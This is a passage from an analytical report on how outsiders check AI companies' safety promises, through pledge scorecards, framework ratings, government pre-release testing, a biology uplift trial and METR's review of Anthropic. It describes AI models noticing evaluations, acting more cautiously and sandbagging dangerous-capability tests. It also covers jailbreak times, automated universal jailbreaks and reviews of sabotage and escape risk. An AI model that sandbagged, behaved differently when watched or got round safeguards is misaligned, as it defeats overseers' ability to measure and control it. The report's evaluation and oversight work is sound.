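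Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average (69%) than those that signed in September (45%). But the July group was the same six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored only 37%. Inflection is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large developer with a stake in its reputation for safety.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

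- *Be precise.* A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.
- *Fit the commitment to the company.* A company that doesn't develop models has little use for a promise to guard their weights.
- *Let the public check.* Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did about each commitment.

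The last recommendation would probably help most, because researchers would no longer have to guess whether a missing document means the work wasn't done. But companies would still be describing their own conduct. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its promises, and Wang and colleagues praised the format but did not accept that every promise on it had been kept. They also rejected some companies' claims. Meta, for instance, said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points for that promise only when a company shared something that wasn't already public.

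### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to check, at least at first, because each company promised to publish a document by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies shortly after that deadline. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge in public. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

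In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them had signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen signatories. Of the six remaining signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

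The Midas Project counted more than six failures because it looked at what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed. Meta and xAI, for example, had published something but still fell short in its view.

The number of companies with published frameworks has not grown since. METR listed the same twelve in December 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. More than two years after the Seoul summit, over a third of the signatories had not published the kind of framework they promised. Some may have written one and shown it only to a regulator, as the EU Code allows, but they pledged in Seoul to publish it.

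Counting frameworks also misses changes to them. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' announcements clearly identified only 36% of the material changes. An AI model did the first round of coding and one person reviewed part of it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a framework's high score may be based on a version that the company has since replaced.

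### SaferAI's scores for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the commitments in each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that specialises in AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

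All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven published nothing about internal audits, and only Anthropic described a role similar to that of an executive in charge of risk.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found across all the frameworks. Suppose one company scores 60% on audits and zero on thresholds, and another does the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 60%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 51%, almost three times the median score.

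| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the totals. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another's practices, perhaps because other industries worked out long ago how to organise audits and assign responsibility. Even the best practices in risk analysis score poorly, which fits the NIST draft's warnings that the science is immature.

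An AI company could object that a standard based on nuclear power is too demanding for a young field, and that one of the study's authors helped design it. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The peer ceiling partly answers the objection, since it includes only practices that some AI company has already put in writing. But it shows only that companies can promise each practice, and a single company might still be unable to carry out all of them.

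### The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more kinds of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected information on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Besides company documents, it used safety benchmarks, incident records and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

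| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Experts can consider things that a checklist misses, such as whether a company's threshold has any effect on its decisions, but their judgements are harder to check. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that all seven experts thought a company mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. Some indicators also have more to do with a company's attitude to the institute and its views than with safety practice, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

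*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose about their models, including the data and computing power behind them and how people use them. According to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which Stanford HAI ranked among the lowest in the index's history.

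All eight developers that the index scored in both of its first two rounds improved, by an average of 19 points, according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind it. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only 1. The researchers took this as a sign that the index, along with other pressure, makes companies more open. Scores later fell, which suggests that the effect doesn't last, although changes in which companies the index covers may explain some of the fall.

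### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

Companies can also report on themselves under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 initiative that produced the 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. The code has 11 commitments, but companies haven't signed it the way they signed the White House commitments. Instead, they can fill in a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the answers in full, according to Longterm Wiki.

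Hiroshima reporting is close to the regular report that Wang and colleagues wanted. If every company has to answer the same question about red-teaming, readers can compare the answers and see who avoided it. But the reports are neither scores nor audits, and readers can't tell from a questionnaire whether the answers are true. The Future of Life Institute includes Hiroshima reporting among its indicators, so a company may improve its grade partly by reporting on itself.

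### Where the rankings agree and clash

| Scoring | What it measures | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence of keeping the White House promises | 16 | 13% to 83%, average 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of safety frameworks | 12 | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Disclosure about models | 13 | Average 40 out of 100 |
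| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice more broadly | 9 | F to C+ |

The rankings agree most about the leading companies' safety work. Anthropic comes first in two of them and second in the White House scores. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rank in almost the same order in the White House scores as in the AI Safety Index, although the evidence for the two is about eighteen months apart. xAI ranks near the bottom on both safety and transparency.

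The two sets of scores differ most clearly on members of the Frontier Model Forum, which lead the White House scores but rank in the middle of the Transparency Index. This is probably because the two give credit for different disclosures. A large developer may publish a long report on dangerous capabilities and reveal almost nothing about its training data. Different standards among the researchers are an unlikely cause, because some of the same people worked on both projects and used a similar method. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent, especially about how they build their models, perhaps because business customers ask for that information.

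The Transparency Index suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, publishing scores may push the lowest-scoring companies towards the middle but give the others little reason to improve.

The percentages are not comparable because they are based on different standards. Anthropic scored 80% on the White House promises, which are fairly modest, and 34% on its safety framework, which was judged against the practices of mature industries. A ranking can also stay the same while standards fall. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first in the latest AI Safety Index even though the reviewers said that it and three rivals had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

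None of the four uses NIST AI 800-1 as its standard. The closest matches are the White House scores for weight security (Objective 3 of the draft) and bounties (Practice 5 under Objective 6). Both scores are among the lowest in the study.

### Silence, good writing and the missing comparison

A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and didn't describe it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them because its documents didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, though one more sentence might have been enough. Companies also have good reason to say little about how they protect their weights, since the details could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each indicator for weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

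A high score can overstate how safely a company behaves. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for positive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. A company with a skilled policy team can therefore raise its score faster than it improves its safety. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice.

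Even a perfect record of what companies did wouldn't show that their promises made them do it. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's first safety framework to September 2023, and OpenAI published one the same year, so the Seoul pledge of May 2024 can't have caused either. At the White House, companies may well have promised what they already planned to do. No study has compared those companies with similar ones that didn't sign, before and after signing, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. Such a study would be difficult now because the Transparency Index began in October 2023, after most of the companies had signed, and the other scorings started later.

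The timing of the safety frameworks weakly suggests that the Seoul deadline, or the publicity around it, had some effect on publication. Some companies published their frameworks in the week of the deadline. The total had reached twelve by March 2025 and then stayed there for at least eighteen months. If companies had been publishing purely for their own reasons, the frameworks would probably have appeared more evenly over time. It is much less clear whether the deadline affected anything else, because a company can write a framework in a few weeks without changing how it tests its models.

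## Tests of models and safeguards by outsiders

An outsider has to attack a company's filter to find out whether it works, since the company's documents can only describe it. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), regularly run such tests, so they can verify some of what companies claim if the companies agree to give them access.

### What the government testers get to see

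CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta had not signed, and the White House was still pressing it to do so in late June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

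According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after their public release, and companies often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers need these versions because they learn very little about a model's knowledge from a refusal. By testing a version without safeguards, they can see what a thief or someone who got past the filter could do with the model. A full assessment also requires testing the ordinary version to see how hard it is to get past the filter.

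Staff from other agencies take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its members include experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Both arrangements could make the threat profiles used for the tests more realistic.

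By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not released. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements, a lot for a small office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million, because it includes part of a loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times that. Both ratios imply that UK AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year.

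The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, also by agreement with the companies. Its published work includes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), when the institute's testers break through a safeguard, they tell the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

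### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that sets some terms for voluntary testing before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which told agencies to design a framework with these steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, based on a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks.
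2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offers two days of access still fits the description. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would apparently not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. By the order's own terms, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

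Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company follows it.

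Some secrecy is useful because developers can't train a model on test questions they haven't seen. But the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The first proposal seems more valuable, since it would add an independent check without revealing the questions.

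The White House Accord, signed in September, focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It doesn't fill in the missing details about government testing.

### Who can delay a release or publish a result

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests, although UK AISI appears to have more influence within its own government, according to Transformer.

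However, other parts of the US government intervened twice in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled them for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026).

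In the second case, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, under pressure from the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By 8 July, the government had cleared the model for wide release, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

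CAISI's tests seem to have mattered more in the second case. Transformer reported that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the decision came mainly from a struggle among people with influence over the president. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate with voluntary tests if the government can take their models off the market. But they can't know which test results would lead to a removal, and a model with good results might still be removed for other reasons.

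In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, pointing to its earlier work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He argues in the letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that open findings help other researchers.

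The pause was still in place in early November, when ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still publishes drafts on testing methods, such as the one on uplift, but they don't include results for particular models.

The public has to rely largely on UK AISI and the companies for test results on American models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos (documents that companies publish alongside their models) both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. These outside findings are more informative than a company's own tests, but the company still writes the document that reports them.

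### How long safeguards hold out

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its experts need to defeat them. The experts often look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules rather than a trick that works for one question. Davies (2025), leader of the institute's red team, gave several figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, and The Star reported a newer one.

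| What the testers tried to defeat | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| One model's safeguards against biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model's safeguards in other harmful areas | 10 minutes |
| Safeguards on an earlier model | 10 minutes |
| Safeguards on a model about six months newer | 7 hours |
| Safeguards against hacking advice on OpenAI's newest chatbot, May 2026 | 6 hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is 42-fold, which is probably the basis for the "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The same announcement says that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

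The 40-fold improvement started from a very low level. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of an attack rose from about $33 to $1,400. That would discourage someone acting on impulse, but would do little to discourage a criminal group that expects to use the method many times. The earlier fraud example was based on an assumed 5% chance that a skilled person would defeat a filter in a week. UK AISI's testers are unusually good, but their times suggest that 5% was too low.

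The gain is also uneven. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found it only in the best-protected models and for certain categories of harmful request. Companies seem to have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, which is a sensible priority but leaves other safeguards weak. The six hours for hacking advice may mean that OpenAI has since strengthened its protection against cyber misuse, but this is only one result on one model, and the task may have differed from those in the earlier tests.

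Protection also varies between companies, and more capable models aren't necessarily safer. Davies reported that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). He attributed the improvements to effort and investment, such as extra training and separate programs that flag harmful conversations. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold companies to their promises, because it means weak safeguards are largely a choice. A company can't reasonably blame the technology if a competitor's safeguards last 40 times as long.

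However, expert hours may become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can carry out most of an attack, even a long one no longer requires many hours of a rare expert's time.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Bypassing a safeguard is dangerous only if the model's answers then help someone do harm. For biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public evidence on whether they do. It is the kind of uplift study that NIST recommends, and it used real laboratory work instead of written questions.

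The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. They had no teacher and no written procedures, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

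The trial's main measure of success was completing three of its five tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Together, these three model the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute, not how well companies protect them.

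| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither the difference on the main measure nor those on individual tasks were statistically significant, although the result for growing cells came close (P = 0.059) and was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.6.

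The trial was too small to show that the models were useless to novices, because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only 6.6% of people without AI succeeded. They calculated that if AI had almost doubled that rate, to 12.3%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance under the usual two-sided test, they would have needed roughly 400 people in each group.

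The results count against the more alarming claims about mid-2025 models, because the trial would almost certainly have shown it if those models had let most novices do this work. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers, especially about assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

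Written tests suggest much greater abilities than these results do. The AI Security Institute reported that models were up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice on laboratory problems. Both findings can be true, because an expert who asks a precise question can recognise a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask. This is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as a measure of how much novices could do.

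The trial's age is a bigger limitation than its size. The newest models that participants used came out in August 2025, near the end of the study, and companies have released several generations since then. Newer models may no longer make the errors in DNA sequences, and people have had more practice with AI. Participants received only four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is also weak evidence about experts or teams, and it did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

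The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. This is a potential conflict of interest, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design. A similar trial of late-2026 models, with several hundred people, would be much more useful to a company deciding on a release now. But it would be expensive, and the company might replace the model before the results came out.

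### What a test before release can miss

Up to 30 days of access may be enough to find a weakness that takes experts seven hours to find, but it is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial. Testers with a short deadline have to rely on quicker tests of knowledge and skill, which seem to exaggerate what a novice could do.

Outside testers may not test the version that customers get. Companies often keep training a model until shortly before release, and UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 used a snapshot. If a company fixes a flaw that testers found in a filter, the published time to defeat the old filter is out of date. Companies can also change a filter after release without changing the model's name. CAISI's agreements allow tests after release, which could catch such changes if the centre has the staff to repeat the tests.

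A model might also notice that it is being tested. If it then behaves more cautiously than usual, its safeguards will look stronger than they are. It might also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills, which is called sandbagging, and so look less capable than it is. Testing a version without safeguards doesn't prevent sandbagging, because a model that has stopped refusing requests can still give poor answers on purpose. Testers can make their questions resemble ordinary use and compare the results with other evidence of the model's ability, but they can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test.

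Outsiders learn less from testing the safeguards of models with public weights, since others can train those safeguards away. The safeguards also seem weaker to begin with. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Testing what a model can do without safeguards is more useful, but it needs to happen before release. CAISI has announced agreements only with American-owned companies. It also evaluates foreign models, but without an agreement it may have to wait until they are public, which is too late for an open model.

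### Whether tests would catch a sudden jump

Even a perfect test measures only the model being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. If one model can't design a new pathogen and the next one can, the developer may see no sign of this in the first model's results. It would learn of the jump only after training the second model, when its staff might already be using it.

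One reply is that advance warning isn't necessary if someone tests every new model before anybody can misuse it. Abilities have also tended to grow at a fairly regular rate. The AI Security Institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model released four months after its predecessor should be about 40% better. If testers find that it is three times better, they know that something unusual has happened and can ask for more time.

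This reply works for jumps that the tests can measure. A test on which models already get full marks can't reveal further improvement, and existing tests may miss an entirely new ability. The reply also assumes that testers see the model early, but a company could use it internally for months before offering it to them. Testing during training, as NIST recommends, would reduce that delay, and a larger margin of safety would allow for some surprises. But CAISI and UK AISI can only ask for early access and more time, and a company that has just made a sudden advance over its competitors may be especially reluctant to agree.

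## Audits and reviews with access inside the company

Auditors compare a company's records, decisions and controls with a stated standard, which might be a statute, a guideline such as NIST AI 800-1 or the company's own safety framework. Outside testers examine the model itself, so they may never find out if a company used a powerful new model internally for months before offering it to them. An auditor could ask when employees first got access and check the answer against the company's logs.

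Test results and audit results can differ. A filter may survive an attack even though the company skipped most of the checks it had promised, and a company can follow all its procedures and still release a weak filter.

What an audit can prove depends heavily on who chooses what the auditor looks at. Suppose the company in the fraud example has promised to red-team its scam filter after every change. It changes the filter 200 times in a year and skips the test for 10 of those changes. Attacking the current filter wouldn't reveal the skipped tests. An auditor who picks 30 changes at random and asks for the test records has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the 10. If the company picks the 30, the chance may be zero.

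### How much access, and how much assurance

METR, the nonprofit that keeps the index of safety frameworks, also evaluates advanced models, and its work has gradually moved from testing towards auditing. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it ran tests and also gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the test results weren't misleading. Written answers are weaker evidence than logs, but they commit the company to specific claims.

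That October, METR went further in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage its work in ways that lead to catastrophe. It showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of this argument, so METR could judge whether the public version was fair. METR conceded that its methods wouldn't work if a developer tried to game the review.

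| What the outsider sees | What the outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the company published what it promised | Scores for the White House commitments |
| The model | Capabilities and safeguards | UK AISI's tests |
| Written answers from the company | Whether test results might mislead | METR's GPT-5 evaluation |
| Unpublished versions of reports | Whether the public version is fair | METR's 2025 pilot review |
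| Internal data and staff | Claims about the company's own work | METR at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Any record the auditor asks for | Whether the company left something out | None of these reviews |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise audits. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommended the lowest level as a baseline for advanced AI in general and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A scale like this would help readers because companies can currently use the word "audit" for both a week of interviews and a year of unrestricted access.

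In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) considered a narrower kind of review, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. They set out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for questions such as who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much the public learns. Such a review could catch a company that ignores its framework, but a company could easily pass by following a weak one.

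### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public example of inside access. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This speedup isn't a misuse risk in the NIST sense, but it matters for misuse because a company that improves its models twice as fast has half as long to test each gain in capability and prepare safeguards for it.

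The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says Anthropic also provided forecasts for a future model and measurements from several stages of training. METR called the access unprecedented, but its staff worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

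Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
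| The same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI raises that to 2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but otherwise considered this split very uncertain.

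The estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR includes Anthropic's recent internal models. Mowshowitz points out that including them also defeats an argument someone could make from the released models alone, that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. METR could place the internal models on the timeline because it knew when most employees had received access to each one, which outside testers usually don't know.

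The team also had to decide how much weight to give employees' accounts. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run, and may be testing ideas that don't work. A reviewer who relied only on staff opinions could have published a figure six times as high as METR's.

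### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that competitors could use the details to speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

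Readers haven't seen METR's stronger case, so they can rely on it only if they trust METR's judgement. Otherwise they are left with the benchmark analysis, where different reasonable choices give results from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR acknowledged that the public has to depend on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Earlier reviews had less of this problem. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions were mostly unimportant to the conclusions. This is probably because the pilot assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, whereas a study of how Anthropic makes such rapid progress contains exactly what a competitor would want to know. This suggests that outsiders will find it easier to publish evidence about safeguards than about the pace of development.

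Anthropic's reason for keeping parts of METR's report secret is plausible, but it applies mainly to publication. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

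Byrne has the better argument. A parliamentary committee isn't going to train a competing model, so the remaining danger is a leak of the report. Anthropic could make a leak less likely by letting a few members or specialist advisers read it in a secure room. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal for the US Congress to use a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. METR has no comparable power and can't pass on the redacted material.

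### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which Brinsa quotes as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low.

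Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private report. The public wording, "less than two", was therefore technically accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the August report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

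On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it had based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have hastened the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and the company's lawyers had their own reasons to be careful about what it told investors.

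METR (2026) found a more basic error when it reviewed the previous edition, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The company had counted one employee's missing answer to a survey question as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

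In both cases, METR accepted the company's conclusion about catastrophic risk but criticised the evidence or the wording. METR also raised the question of the threshold, which was far more awkward for Anthropic than a miscounted survey, so its agreement with the conclusions is unlikely to be a sign that the reviewers were too friendly. The findings also had practical value, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report after the review.

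### The limits of an invitation

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the split would have helped people judge whether safety research was keeping up. An auditor with a right to the data could have finished the check.

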